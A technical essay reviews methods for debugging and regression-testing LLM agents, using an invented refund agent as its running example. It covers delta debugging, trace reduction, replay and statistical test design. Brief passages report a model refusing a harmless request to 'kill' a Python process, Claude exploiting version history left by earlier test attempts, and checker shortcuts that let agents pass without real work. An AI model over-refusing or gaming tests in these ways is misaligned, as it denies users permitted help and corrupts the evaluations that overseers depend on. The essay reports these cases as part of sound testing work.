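In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) applied the method at Amazon to an internal service that compares signed contracts with the data an analyst has entered. The service kept reporting that account numbers differed when they were the same. Its input contained 502 paragraphs of instructions, contract text and data.

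Having the model cite the paragraphs it uses can narrow the input before delta debugging (ddmin) starts. In one case, each of 502 paragraphs was wrapped in a unique marker, and the model was told to cite the markers in its reasoning. It cited 21 paragraphs, which ddmin reduced to 3 in 28 runs: one instruction, one piece of the contract and one piece of the data. The instruction required the 12-digit account number to "strictly match", but one version of the number had hyphens. The error disappeared after developers changed the instruction.

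The study describes this as a reduction from 502 segments to 3, but most of that reduction came from the model's own citations. Zhu and colleagues tested whether such citations are reliable by asking 11 models questions about an invented family. The models answered correctly every time when given only the paragraphs they had cited. Without those paragraphs, ten of the models were right at most 5% of the time, and the other found a longer route to the answer in 23.3% of cases. This is good evidence that citations are reliable for questions with a clear chain of facts, but weaker evidence for an agent's mistakes, where the cause may be something the model never mentions.

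Zhu and colleagues also kept the full input when they tested a subset. They wrote the beginning of the model's reply, citing only the chosen paragraphs, and let the model finish it. The three paragraphs therefore explain the error, but the experiment doesn't show that they would produce it if they were the whole input. A developer would have to run them alone before using them as a regression test.

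For errors that come and go, Zhu and colleagues use a score that needs no removals. They run the same input several times and compare the failing runs with the passing ones. If $R_f$ is the set of failing runs, $R_p$ the set of passing runs, and $R_f^s$ and $R_p^s$ the runs in each set that cite paragraph $s$, then

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{|R_f^s|}{|R_f|}-\frac{|R_p^s|}{|R_p|}$$

A score of 1 means that every failing run cited the paragraph and no passing run did. Ten runs on one contract gave three different answers about the customer's spending commitment. The highest-scoring paragraphs showed that the instructions didn't specify whether an amendment overrides the main contract. After a change to the instructions, all ten new runs were correct. The score measures only correlation, but ten runs take much less compute than a full search.

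DDOR looks for the smallest part of a harmless prompt that makes a model refuse to answer. It removes whole sentences first and then single words. One model refused to explain how to "kill" a background Python process, and DDOR reduced the prompt to the word "kill". The model answered when "terminate" replaced "kill". The search took about 14 model calls per prompt on average, but the prompts were only about 10 to 20 tokens long, so we can't infer much about how many calls an agent's context would need.

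When Zhou and colleagues rewrote only the fragments DDOR had found, refusals fell by 86% on one benchmark and 52% on another. When the model still refused, the prompt may have contained a second trigger, or the rewrite may have kept the first. They therefore describe a fragment as sufficient to cause a refusal, but not as its only cause.

### Reducing whole agent runs

Among these studies, *VERSE* comes closest to reducing a failed agent run. It analyses 298 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix software bugs. For each attempt, a language model reads the trace and proposes a small set of messages to keep. The researchers start a fresh copy of the project, execute only the actions in that set, and let the agent continue by itself. They accept the reduction if the final code fails exactly the same tests as the code from the original attempt.

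They found an acceptable reduction for 78.9% of the runs, and the median run shrank from 129 messages to 8. Requiring the same tests to fail matters because a shortened run may reproduce only some of the failures. In one run of 103 messages, the original code failed 14 tests. The first two proposed reductions, with 8 and 12 messages, reproduced only 5 of those failures. A different set of 12 messages reproduced all 14.

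These numbers probably overstate how much the chosen messages explain. After the last kept action the agent works on the bug again, and if the bug is too hard for it, it may fail the same tests from any starting point. Running the agent from the original request alone would show how often this happens, but *VERSE* reports no such comparison. For successful runs, 4 of 127 messages were enough for the median run to succeed again, presumably because the agent could redo most of the work, which suggests that the concern is justified. A model's proposals also don't guarantee 1-minimality, since nobody tested whether each of the remaining 8 messages was necessary.

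*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) reduces successful runs. Coding agents often leave edits from abandoned ideas in their final code. TRIM groups an agent's edits by the test runs between them and tries removing whole groups, then files, then single edits. It keeps a removal if the code still passes its tests. In one fix for the Linux kernel, only 3 of the 21 changed lines were necessary. Across four agent systems, TRIM removed 18% to 33% of the unnecessary code with about half as much testing as ordinary delta debugging.

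TRIM preserves a success, so its results don't show how well the method would find the cause of a failure. But its way of grouping edits should be useful for failures too. Steps an agent took to pursue one idea probably depend on one another, and removing them together avoids many invalid candidates. Mathai and colleagues also asked agents to shorten their own code changes. Depending on the system, 3.8% to 44.9% of the results either broke the code or were longer than before. The removals a model proposes therefore need a test run, as in *VERSE*.

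None of these studies reduces an agent's history, documents, tools and database rows together. *VERSE* removes recorded actions and the file changes they made, but leaves the rest of the project unchanged. There is good evidence that failed coding runs contain a lot of removable material, but no comparable measurement exists for an agent like the refund agent, whose failure depends on business data.

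### When the smaller case is misleading

A reduced state may fail for a different reason than the original. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses delta debugging to help a language model translate old COBOL programs, warns that a check that accepts any failure can lead to a shorter input that crashes because of another bug. For the refund agent, "the customer didn't receive €18" would be such a check, because it still reports a failure when the order is removed and the agent pays nothing. The question used in the refund search avoids this. SEDCoT first tries to repair a program using the full failing input and reduces the input only in the last round, because reducing it earlier could lead the model to an overly narrow fix.

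Some failures depend on how much material is in the context. For example, an agent might pick an outdated policy because the search returns forty similar documents and the current one is near the bottom. If the developer cuts the results to two documents, the agent may choose correctly every time. Earlier mistakes in the history can also contribute to a failure. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) restarted agents from the same environment state in simulated household tasks, with and without their earlier failed actions in the context, and the agents were more successful without them. A developer who removes such mistakes from a trace may therefore remove the cause of the failure. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) addresses a further problem, which is that removing a mistake from the history can do harm if its effects remain in the environment.

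This kind of failure can become less frequent during a search without the developer noticing. If each removed document lowers the failure rate by a few points, no single removal looks important, and a candidate that fails half the time still has an even chance of meeting the 3-in-5 rule. The developer should compare the final state with the original, not just with the previous candidate. If the failure rate has fallen a lot, the removed documents mattered as a group.

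A shortened history may also be unlike anything an agent would produce. The fragments that DDOR found include "funds without suspicion?", which a person wouldn't ask. A conversation in which the refund agent calculates compensation before reading any policy is just as odd, and the model may respond to the missing step instead of the original problem. Starting earlier and letting the agent write its own history avoids this but makes the runs longer.

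*ProbeAgent* (2026) offers another way to check a suspected cause, using "sibling tasks" that keep the condition that seems to trigger the failure but change the subject, data or answer format. A sibling of the refund case could be a question about a washing machine warranty, with an old and a new version of the terms in the search results. If the agent opens the old version again, the mistake probably doesn't depend on the details of the late order.

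## Writing the test from the restored state

The reduced state of the invented refund agent contains a customer's request, one late order, the current compensation policy and an outdated one. To turn it into a regression test, the developer still has to write a pass/fail checker and decide how much of the agent to run.

### How much of the agent to run

| Form of test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
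|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | A failure anywhere in the run, including work the agent never does | A failure that needs a rare situation |
| Continue from the restored state to the end | Whether the agent still makes the mistake, and whether it recovers | Faults in the steps before that state |
| Check only the next decision | A wrong tool or a wrong argument at that point | Later mistakes, and later recovery |
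| Run chosen components live and serve recorded results for the rest | The effect of changing those components | Faults in any part that comes from the record |

Only a full rerun shows whether a new version still gets into the bad situation, but it is a poor test when that situation is rare. If an agent mishandles a timeout that occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 full reruns will include the timeout. Starting from the restored state exposes the agent to the timeout every time.

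The weakness of a restored state is that its prefix came from the old version, and a new version might never have taken those steps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how much this matters for OpenAI's chat models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They cut real conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. They forecast 1.7 cases of one behaviour per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the live one. They estimate that with a perfect test environment, the largest error from using conversations with the older GPT-5.2 would have been about 2.5-fold.

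So an unrealistic payment service may well distort a test of the refund agent more than a prefix from last month's version of the agent would. But the evidence is indirect, because the main experiments excluded coding agents and a long agent run may depend more on its early steps than a chat does.

Checking only the next decision takes one model call, so a developer can easily repeat it many times. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, reports in *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025) that about half of its test cases for four of its own agents took this form. The harness stops just before it executes the tool call, and the test checks the tool's name and arguments. LangChain's *agent evaluation readiness checklist* warns that such tests may break while a team is still changing its tool definitions.

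A one-step test can also reject a good agent. A new version of the refund agent might sensibly list the available policies before opening one, and fail because listing them isn't the action specified in the test. The developer can avoid this by letting the agent continue until it opens a policy or requests a payment. However, a test that ends when the agent opens the right policy won't detect a mistake in calculating the refund.

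When a test replays a conversation, the recorded customer can't react to a new reply. If the old agent asked "Shall I refund you?" and the new one asks for the order number, the recorded "yes, please" makes no sense. LangChain checks each reply before sending the next recorded message and fails the test at once if the reply is unexpected. That keeps the conversation coherent but may fail an agent for asking a reasonable question. Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often use a second model to play the user. A simulated customer can answer the new question, but it also adds variation between runs.

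### Chronicle: running some parts live

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software for testing a change to one part of an agent while the rest repeats a recorded incident. The developer first marks the agent's *boundaries*, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides which component acts next. Whenever a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves an *envelope* containing the input, the output and details such as the model version. It labels the envelopes by boundary and occurrence, so three model calls in a loop are labeled agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].

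In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so the test covers only the ordinary code between the boundaries. In a *cut-point replay*, the developer chooses some crossings to run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded outputs for the rest.

In one of the incidents, an agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 of shares. It reads the amount as a number of shares and orders the sale of 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test replays the recorded response to the first model call, so the same faulty order reaches the trading tool, which runs live. The test fails if the tool has no guard and sells the shares, and passes if a cap on order value makes the tool refuse.

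Chronicle also checks the number of calls. The third crossing of a boundary gets the third envelope, so if new code calls a recorded tool three times and the record holds only two results, the replay stops with an error. Too few calls also stop the replay. The check doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if their numbers stay the same. It also doesn't cover a boundary the developer forgot to mark, since that call runs live.

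Chawla and Koul built six incidents, including an oversized refund, an invoice in the wrong currency and the deletion of a production file. For all six, the test failed on the unguarded code and passed on both the guarded code and a harmless edit. The tests also still passed after all 30 unrelated wording changes. Running the suite once took 3.6 milliseconds because no test calls a real model.

They then made 192 altered versions of the guarded tools, each with one small change such as > replaced by ≥, and checked whether the tests gave a different verdict. The tests caught 51. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the other 141, because the change made no difference for the recorded input. The remaining 31 changed details that the checker is designed to ignore, such as a status label, and still blocked the unsafe action. The tests therefore caught 62% of the 82 versions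 that behaved differently on the recorded input.

A similar change could easily go unnoticed in the refund example. Suppose a guard should block refunds above €20, but a programmer writes "€20 or more". Both versions block the recorded €27 request, so a test built from this incident passes even though the guard wrongly denies refunds to customers owed exactly €20.

When every boundary returned its recorded result, the same tests caught none of the 192 versions, which was inevitable because the altered code never ran. An ordinary unit test that calls the guarded tool with the recorded arguments would be a more informative comparison. It would probably catch much the same versions in these incidents, and it needs no replay software. Cut-point replay should be more useful when the developer also wants to see what the agent does after the tool refuses.

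The benchmark can't show this, because it uses fixed programs in place of models. Each incident has only three steps (model, tool, model), with no loops, retries or teams of agents, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and checks together. The six correct verdicts show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence of how many faults it would find in a deployed agent. The software also can't yet record parallel tool calls or replay an error that a recorded tool raised, so it couldn't reproduce a failure that began with a timeout.

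Any part of the agent that the repair changes has to run live. To test a guard on the refund agent's payment tool, the developer can replay the model's recorded €27 request and run the tool against a test account. To test a new prompt, the developer has to run the model live from the policy choice onwards. If the model's decisions came from the record, the agent would open the outdated policy regardless of the prompt, and even a good repair would fail the test.

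The reverse arrangement runs the model live and serves every tool result from the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this *mock replay* and proposes it for comparing a new model with an old one on past investigations of system faults, without contacting the live systems. It works as long as the new model requests the same data. Models often choose different actions after a switch, as the restart experiments on coding agents showed, and the record contains no results for queries that weren't made in the original run.

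### Checking the result, the actions or the text

A checker can examine the final state of the environment, the agent's actions or the text it wrote. LangChain gives an example that checks all three. A user tells a calendar agent never to schedule meetings before 9 a.m. A program can check that the agent edited its memory file, and either a text search for "9am" or a language model can check that the file now contains the preference. A language model also judges whether the reply confirmed the change.

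Anthropic recommends writing checks in ordinary code where possible, because code is fast and gives the same result each time. Model judges are for qualities that code can't measure, such as whether the agent explained a refund clearly. Since judges did poorly at spotting failed runs from the trace alone, they need narrow questions and the facts to answer them. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, letting judges answer "Unknown" when they have too little information, and regularly comparing their answers with those of human experts.

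A checker that follows the recorded path too closely will reject good work. Suppose the developer lists the calls from a successful refund run and requires the same calls in the same order. An agent that reads the policy before it reads the customer's order would fail. So would one that opens both policies, compares their dates and pays the correct €18. Anthropic found this kind of checking too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. It advises that grading what the agent produced is often better.

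Checks on the result can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better outcome. The same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The checker had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and some instructions were ambiguous. The model's score rose to 95% after corrections to the tasks and checkers and a move to a less restrictive harness.

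A checker that tests only the result misses failures in the agent's steps, such as paying €18 without checking the delivery record. It would also pass an agent that applies the 10% rate but ignores the €20 cap, because 10% of a €180 order is only €18.

### Assertions about the path

The test should therefore check the path, but only for what every correct run must do or avoid. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents such checks for agents that rewrite their own skills, which are reusable instructions and code. A rewritten skill must pass tests drawn from earlier successful and failed runs before the agent adopts it. The tests contain three kinds of assertion, shown here with invented examples for the refund agent.

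| Assertion | What it checks | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The result is right, whatever its wording | The agent requests €18 for the late order |
| Trace | The agent took a step that the result can hide | It read the current policy before requesting payment |
| Negative | The agent avoided a pattern from a failed run | It never requests more than the current policy allows |

In one example, a skill removes duplicate passages from search results and then ranks them. A rewritten version ranks better but no longer removes the duplicates. On searches without duplicates, the answers stay the same, so outcome assertions pass. A trace assertion fails if it requires the skill to remove duplicates before ranking, and the agent can then restore that step while keeping the better ranking.

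The trace assertion has to be specific enough to catch the original failure. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* shows a short test that gives an agent a weather question and requires it to call web search, which catches an agent that answers from memory. For the refund agent, the assertion has to name the current version as well as require a call to the policy tool.

Yi and colleagues tested their method on 300 harmful and 300 harmless skill edits. With outcome assertions alone, it missed 20% of the harmful edits and wrongly rejected 13% of the harmless ones. With all three kinds of assertion, those rates fell to 11% and 8%. However, 96 of the harmful edits removed a needed preparatory step, which trace assertions are well suited to catch. The gain may be smaller for a different mix of faults.

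They also compared their assertions with stored answers that a new version had to match exactly. With stored answers, 97.2% of inputs the agent had already seen passed, but only 71.0% of reworded inputs did. With assertions, the rates were 96.1% and 90.3%. A team that relies on exact matches would spend much of its time investigating failures caused by a customer's choice of words.

When an outcome needed a judge, Yi and colleagues took the majority of five votes, cast by three models from different developers. The method missed 11% of harmful edits with this panel and 14% to 16% with a single judge. The panel costs more, so it makes most sense for assertions that can block a release.

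A test taken from an old run can preserve an old mistake. Yi and colleagues recorded the faulty outputs of 60 skills as if someone had verified them, then proposed the correct repairs. The resulting tests blocked 31% of the repairs. Dropping any outcome assertion that contradicted the known right answer reduced this to 8%, but this works only if someone knows that answer. For the refund test, the developer should calculate the €18 from the policy rather than copy it from a run that merely looks successful.

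The method is weakest on irreversible outside actions, the kind that makes the refund failure serious. It missed 47% of edits that led to such actions, such as sending something before validating it, and 34% of edits that left unwanted state behind between calls. Yi and colleagues explain that a single run in a freshly reset environment doesn't expose state that carries over. The refund agent still needs a guard on live payments, even if it has a good regression test.

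### From one incident to a family of cases

A test built from one recorded order covers only one input, so a developer could make it pass by adding an instruction about that customer's order. A fix this narrow fails once the test includes a few more cases.

| Invented case | Right result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late order of €180 | €18 | The agent uses the outdated policy |
| Late order of €200 | €20 | The guard blocks a refund at the cap |
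| Late order of €300 | €20 | The agent forgets the cap |
| Order of €180 that arrived on time | No payment | The agent pays everyone who complains |
| Warranty question, with old and new terms | The new terms | The agent picks outdated documents on other topics too |

The on-time order matters because tests that reward only one behaviour encourage too much of it. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in its own product. Testing only whether the model searches when it should could produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team also included questions the model should answer from its own knowledge.

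A developer who doesn't know the right result for a new case may still know how two results should be related. Huo and colleagues point to metamorphic testing, an established technique that checks such relations without a stored answer. For the refund agent, changing a late order from €80 to €160 should double the compensation, and adding a remark about the weather should leave it unchanged. These checks can miss an error that affects both runs. For example, an agent using the outdated policy would pass the doubling check, because 15% of the order value also doubles.

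The warranty question is a sibling task of the kind *ProbeAgent* builds automatically. After a failed run, a model writes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, where in the task it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. ProbeAgent builds each sibling around the triggering condition. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might require it to query a database and save the result in another format.

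The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a model judge decides whether the same error has returned. Let $H_{j,t}$ be 1 if the error returns in attempt $t$ at sibling $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $m$ siblings, the number in which the error returns is

$$\rho=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_t H_{j,t}$$

so several recurrences in one sibling count once. The researchers attribute the error to the agent's general behaviour if it returns in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings. If it returns in none of them, they call it specific to the original task.

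They tested 119 explanations but drew no conclusion about 25 of them, which had fewer than three siblings. In the other 94 cases, 20 errors met the two-thirds standard, 26 recurred less often, and 48 didn't recur. About half of these 94 explanations therefore had no support beyond the original task. Some of them may have been wrong, and others may describe errors that are real but rare. An error that occurs in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of not occurring in nine attempts.

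An error that recurs across sibling tasks justifies several regression tests on different subjects. An error that occurs only in the original task still deserves its own test, since the company's customers will bring that task again, but the developer shouldn't expect to learn much from it about other tasks.

Generated cases need careful review before anyone relies on them. When the researchers checked 20 of their finished environments by hand, one had a wrong expected value, and six had either a wrong value or an unclear output format. Developers using a suite with that many defects would end up looking for faults that don't exist.

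### When to accept a test

Before adding a test to the suite, the developer should run it on several versions of the agent whose verdicts are known in advance:

1. The old version fails.
2. A version with a known fix passes.
3. Versions with harmless changes pass.
4. An agent that does nothing fails.

The old version has to fail the test for the original reason. If it fails because the test database lacks a table, every later version will fail too, even if it fixes the original problem. The developer should read some of the failed runs to make sure the agent opened the outdated policy.

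The known fix shows that the task is solvable and that the checker recognises a solution. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and says that if a strong model fails all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. If nobody has repaired the agent yet, the developer can check whether the test can pass by using a temporary instruction that names the current policy, though this would be a bad permanent repair.

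Harmless changes include a reworded prompt, a different order of look-ups and a replacement tool that returns the same facts in another format. Replacement tools are a good case to try because they caused the most wrong rejections in the study by Yi and colleagues, at 10%. The team will soon ignore a test that fails whenever somebody edits the prompt.

A checker made only of prohibitions will pass an agent that does nothing. "No refund above €20" is a sensible rule, but an agent that ignores every customer satisfies it. *ProbeAgent* requires every new task to fail an agent that does nothing and pass the reference solution. These two checks rejected 349 candidates over 1,451 rounds of task building.

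A separate model then reviewed the instructions and checker of each candidate that had passed the two checks, and rejected another 638. The most common defect, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 323 rounds the checker didn't measure the requested result, and in 255 it tested for something that wasn't in the instructions. Running the reference solution and an idle agent can't reveal a shortcut because neither tries one, so a person or a model has to read the checker and look for ways an agent could cheat it.

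Each run also needs a fresh environment. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. In the refund test, the agent could copy the €18 payment from a log left by a successful run.

Once the developer starts comparing versions, the test itself has to stay the same. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) lets an agent adapt supporting files and test data to get old software tests running again, but not change the tests' inputs, assertions or expected results. When Yi and colleagues kept the tests fixed while an agent repaired a rejected skill, 9% of the repaired versions that passed had damaged older abilities, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests with the repaired version in view.

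### The refund test

The test below, in pseudocode, starts from the reduced state. It lets the agent act freely but stops it before the payment goes out.

```
test refund_uses_current_policy:
    bad = 0
    repeat until 30 runs are complete:
        world = fresh_copy(reduced_refund_state)
        run = run_agent(world, stop_before = "issue_refund", max_steps = 20)

        if run.had_infrastructure_error:
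            discard this run and start another

        pay = run.pending_payment          # empty if there is none
        ok = pay exists
             and pay.order == world.late_order
             and pay.amount == 18.00
             and run.has_read(world.current_policy)

        if not ok:
            bad = bad + 1

    pass if bad <= 3
```

The checker doesn't require a particular order of steps, and the agent may open the outdated policy as long as it also reads the current one and requests the right amount. An agent that does nothing fails all 30 runs. If the test service crashes, the run doesn't count, because the crash isn't evidence about the agent's choice. The developer should still look into frequent crashes, in case the agent's calls are causing them.

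The test allows up to three bad runs to account for unrelated errors. Suppose the old agent fails in 30% of runs from this state, and the repaired one still gets the amount wrong in 4%. The old agent has a 0.9% chance of passing the test, and the repaired agent has a 3.1% chance of failing it. If the test allowed no bad runs, the repaired agent would fail it 71% of the time.

A test that checked only which policy the agent read would avoid most of these unrelated errors and need fewer runs. But it would also pass an agent that reads the current policy and still pays €27. A team that changes its prompts several times a day might run the short test after each change and the full one before a release.

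To check that the agent sends only one payment and tells the customer the right amount, the developer needs another test that runs to the end with a simulated payment service.

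## Keeping the tests informative as agents and models change

The refund test runs the agent 30 times, which is enough to tell a 30% failure rate from a 4% one. Detecting smaller differences takes more runs, and the team pays for those runs again whenever it edits a prompt or switches models.

If a new version of an agent completes 20 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. An agent that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure, because $0.86^{20}\approx0.05$. After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 runs.

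Comparing two versions takes more runs because chance affects both results. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the pass rates that the developer wants to tell apart, and $\bar p$ their average. Each version then needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. The constant 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes 62 runs of each version. A fall from 90% to 80% takes 199.

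*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a test needs about 100 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in pass rate, if it looks only for falls. That matches a comparison against an old pass rate already known to be 90%. If the team has to measure both versions, meeting the same standard takes about 217 runs of each. At 100 runs per test, a suite of 50 tests needs 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj prices at $25,000 to $75,000 for complex tasks. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or three cents each, so the price depends mostly on how long the agent works.

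A sequential test saves runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj adapts Abraham Wald's version, which keeps a running score comparing how well the results fit two pass rates. To distinguish a 70% pass rate from a 90% one, each pass changes the score by $\ln(0.7/0.9)$, or −0.25, and each failure by $\ln(0.3/0.1)$, or +1.10. The developer rejects the agent version if the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it if the score falls to −1.56. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of rejecting a version that passes 90% of the time and a 20% chance of accepting one that passes 70%. Starting from the first run, seven straight passes are enough to accept a version, and three straight failures are enough to reject it. The test takes about 13 runs on average if the true rate is 90% and 15 if it is 70%, compared with 25 for a fixed-length test. If the budget runs out before the score reaches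 either limit, the result is "inconclusive", and the team shouldn't count it as a pass.

### Many tests or many runs

A team that can run each version 300 times might run 5 tests 60 times each or 100 tests 3 times each. The 5-test suite has nearly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in any given test's pass rate from 90% to 70%, but it covers only five past failures.

The large suite covers a hundred tests but gives little information about each one. A test with a 90% pass rate fails at least once in three runs 27% of the time, so about 27 healthy tests will look suspicious. A test whose pass rate has fallen to 70% fails at least once 66% of the time, and the developer can't pick it out from the others. The large suite can detect a general decline, such as a fall in the average pass rate from 90% to 82%.

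A reasonable compromise is to run every test a few times, then run the ones with suspicious results again in a larger batch. The developer should judge those tests by the new runs alone, because they were chosen for their bad first results. Tests for expensive failures, such as wrong payments, should get the larger number of runs from the start.

Jarmak recommends comparing versions test by test. If both versions are run on the same tests, the developer can average the differences between their results on each test. Some tests are harder than others, but this affects both versions equally and mostly cancels out.

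### Flaky tests

In large software projects, between 2% and 16% of test failures are flaky, according to research Bhardwaj cites. Developers commonly rerun a failed test and accept the change if the test then passes. With an agent, this can hide the fault the test is meant to find. The old refund agent fails in 30% of runs, so a rule that allows three attempts and accepts any pass would let it through 97% of the time.

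When a test passes on some runs and fails on others, the developer needs to know whether the agent or the test is causing the variation. The developer can check by replaying the recorded actions of a single run several times in the test environment and applying the checker each time. If the verdict changes, the test is at fault, perhaps because a model judge is inconsistent or a database copy loads slowly, and the team should stop using it to block releases until it is fixed. If the verdict stays the same, the variation probably comes from the agent, and the team can use the failure rate to measure the agent's reliability.

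For some rules, even one failure should block a release. Huo and colleagues suggest property-based testing, which checks a property that should hold in every run instead of comparing the output with a stored answer. A program could generate hundreds of late orders and check that no refund exceeds the cap. The runs then cover many situations, although a result with no failures is still subject to the $3/n$ limit.

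### Histories written by another model

A test that starts from a saved state gives the new model a history that an older model wrote. Even if the new model would never have taken those steps, it has to continue from them, and it may correct the old model's mistake or imitate it.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check those solutions, and asked for a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten competition maths problems, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. In an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions have a measurable structure, models' attempts were structurally closer to the wrong solutions when they had seen them than when they hadn't. Telling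 the models that the earlier solution was wrong didn't remove the effect.

These were single problems, with the wrong solution presented as a draft. In a replay, the old model's steps appear as the new model's own, which may make them harder to reject. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into models' records of their own earlier turns. It found that accuracy on later turns fell as the share of errors rose, and that larger models were no less susceptible.

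A model that solves a problem from a clean start may still fail it when the conversation already contains a mistake. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), the correlation between models' accuracy on each problem with and without an earlier mistake was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about agents. In its experiments, one model started fixing a software bug and another took over partway, with no message announcing the change. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over seven handoff points. In the last column, the second model kept the first one's file changes but didn't see its history.

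| Model that finishes | Model that started | Finisher working alone | With the full history | With the file changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

The stronger models did worse when they continued a weaker model's work, and the weaker models did better when they continued a stronger model's work. A regression suite can mislead in the same two ways. Tests recorded from an old, weak model may make its replacement look worse than it is. If a team switches to a smaller, cheaper model, that model may look better than it is, because the expensive model has already done the difficult part in each saved prefix.

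The size of the effect depends on the task. When Ganz and colleagues repeated the GPT experiment on web research questions, the stronger model recovered 96% of the gap between the two models, compared with 36% on the software bugs. Information a weak model finds on the web may be useful to any model that takes over.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 pairs of models on conversations in which the second model wrote only the last reply. On an instruction-following task, the second model's success rate differed from its usual rate by −8 to +13 points. Eighteen of the 72 differences were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about four. In a question-answering task, some models stuck to the earlier model's answers even though the source text was still in the context. An agent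 with both an outdated and a current policy in its context could likewise stay with the outdated one because an earlier step had used it.

### Continuing the saved run or starting again

Where the developer cuts the run also affects the result. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed maths solutions by a small model at ten points and continued each one 16 times. Continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but in the examples shown, success dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. Similarly, in an example from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a model that kept the first 75% of a wrong solution continued along a similar wrong line. A test that starts after such a drop mainly measures whether the agent can recover from earlier mistakes.

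A test of recovery can miss a real improvement. In the refund example, suppose the saved prefix already contains the outdated policy, and both the old and the new agent then pay the wrong amount 90% of the time. The old agent opens that policy in 30% of full runs and the new one in 1%. The chance of failing this way is

$$P(\text{reach the state})\times P(\text{fail from it})$$

or 27% for the old agent and 0.9% for the new one. The test from the saved prefix shows no change at all.

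Full reruns may never reach a rare situation, so *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts each recorded run just before a known failure.

Tests that replay old prefixes and tests in which the model writes its own history are most useful together. Khraishi and colleagues propose running a "handoff regression" before switching models, in which the team replays old prefixes through the new model. Comparing the result with the new model's performance on histories it wrote itself shows how much the old history affects the new model. If the difference is large, the developer should let the new model write the steps before the decision being tested.

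### Tests from a sample of real traffic

OpenAI has used saved histories on a much larger scale. In December 2025 it described "production evaluations", which regenerate replies from real logged conversations. Williams and colleagues built on this method in the forecasts they published in June 2026. Because the researchers sample conversations at random, they don't need to know in advance which ones will cause trouble.

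After the new model writes its replies, an automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A model grader then counts instances of 20 known kinds. After release, the researchers use the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

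OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Simulating deployment also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content changed by at least half. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

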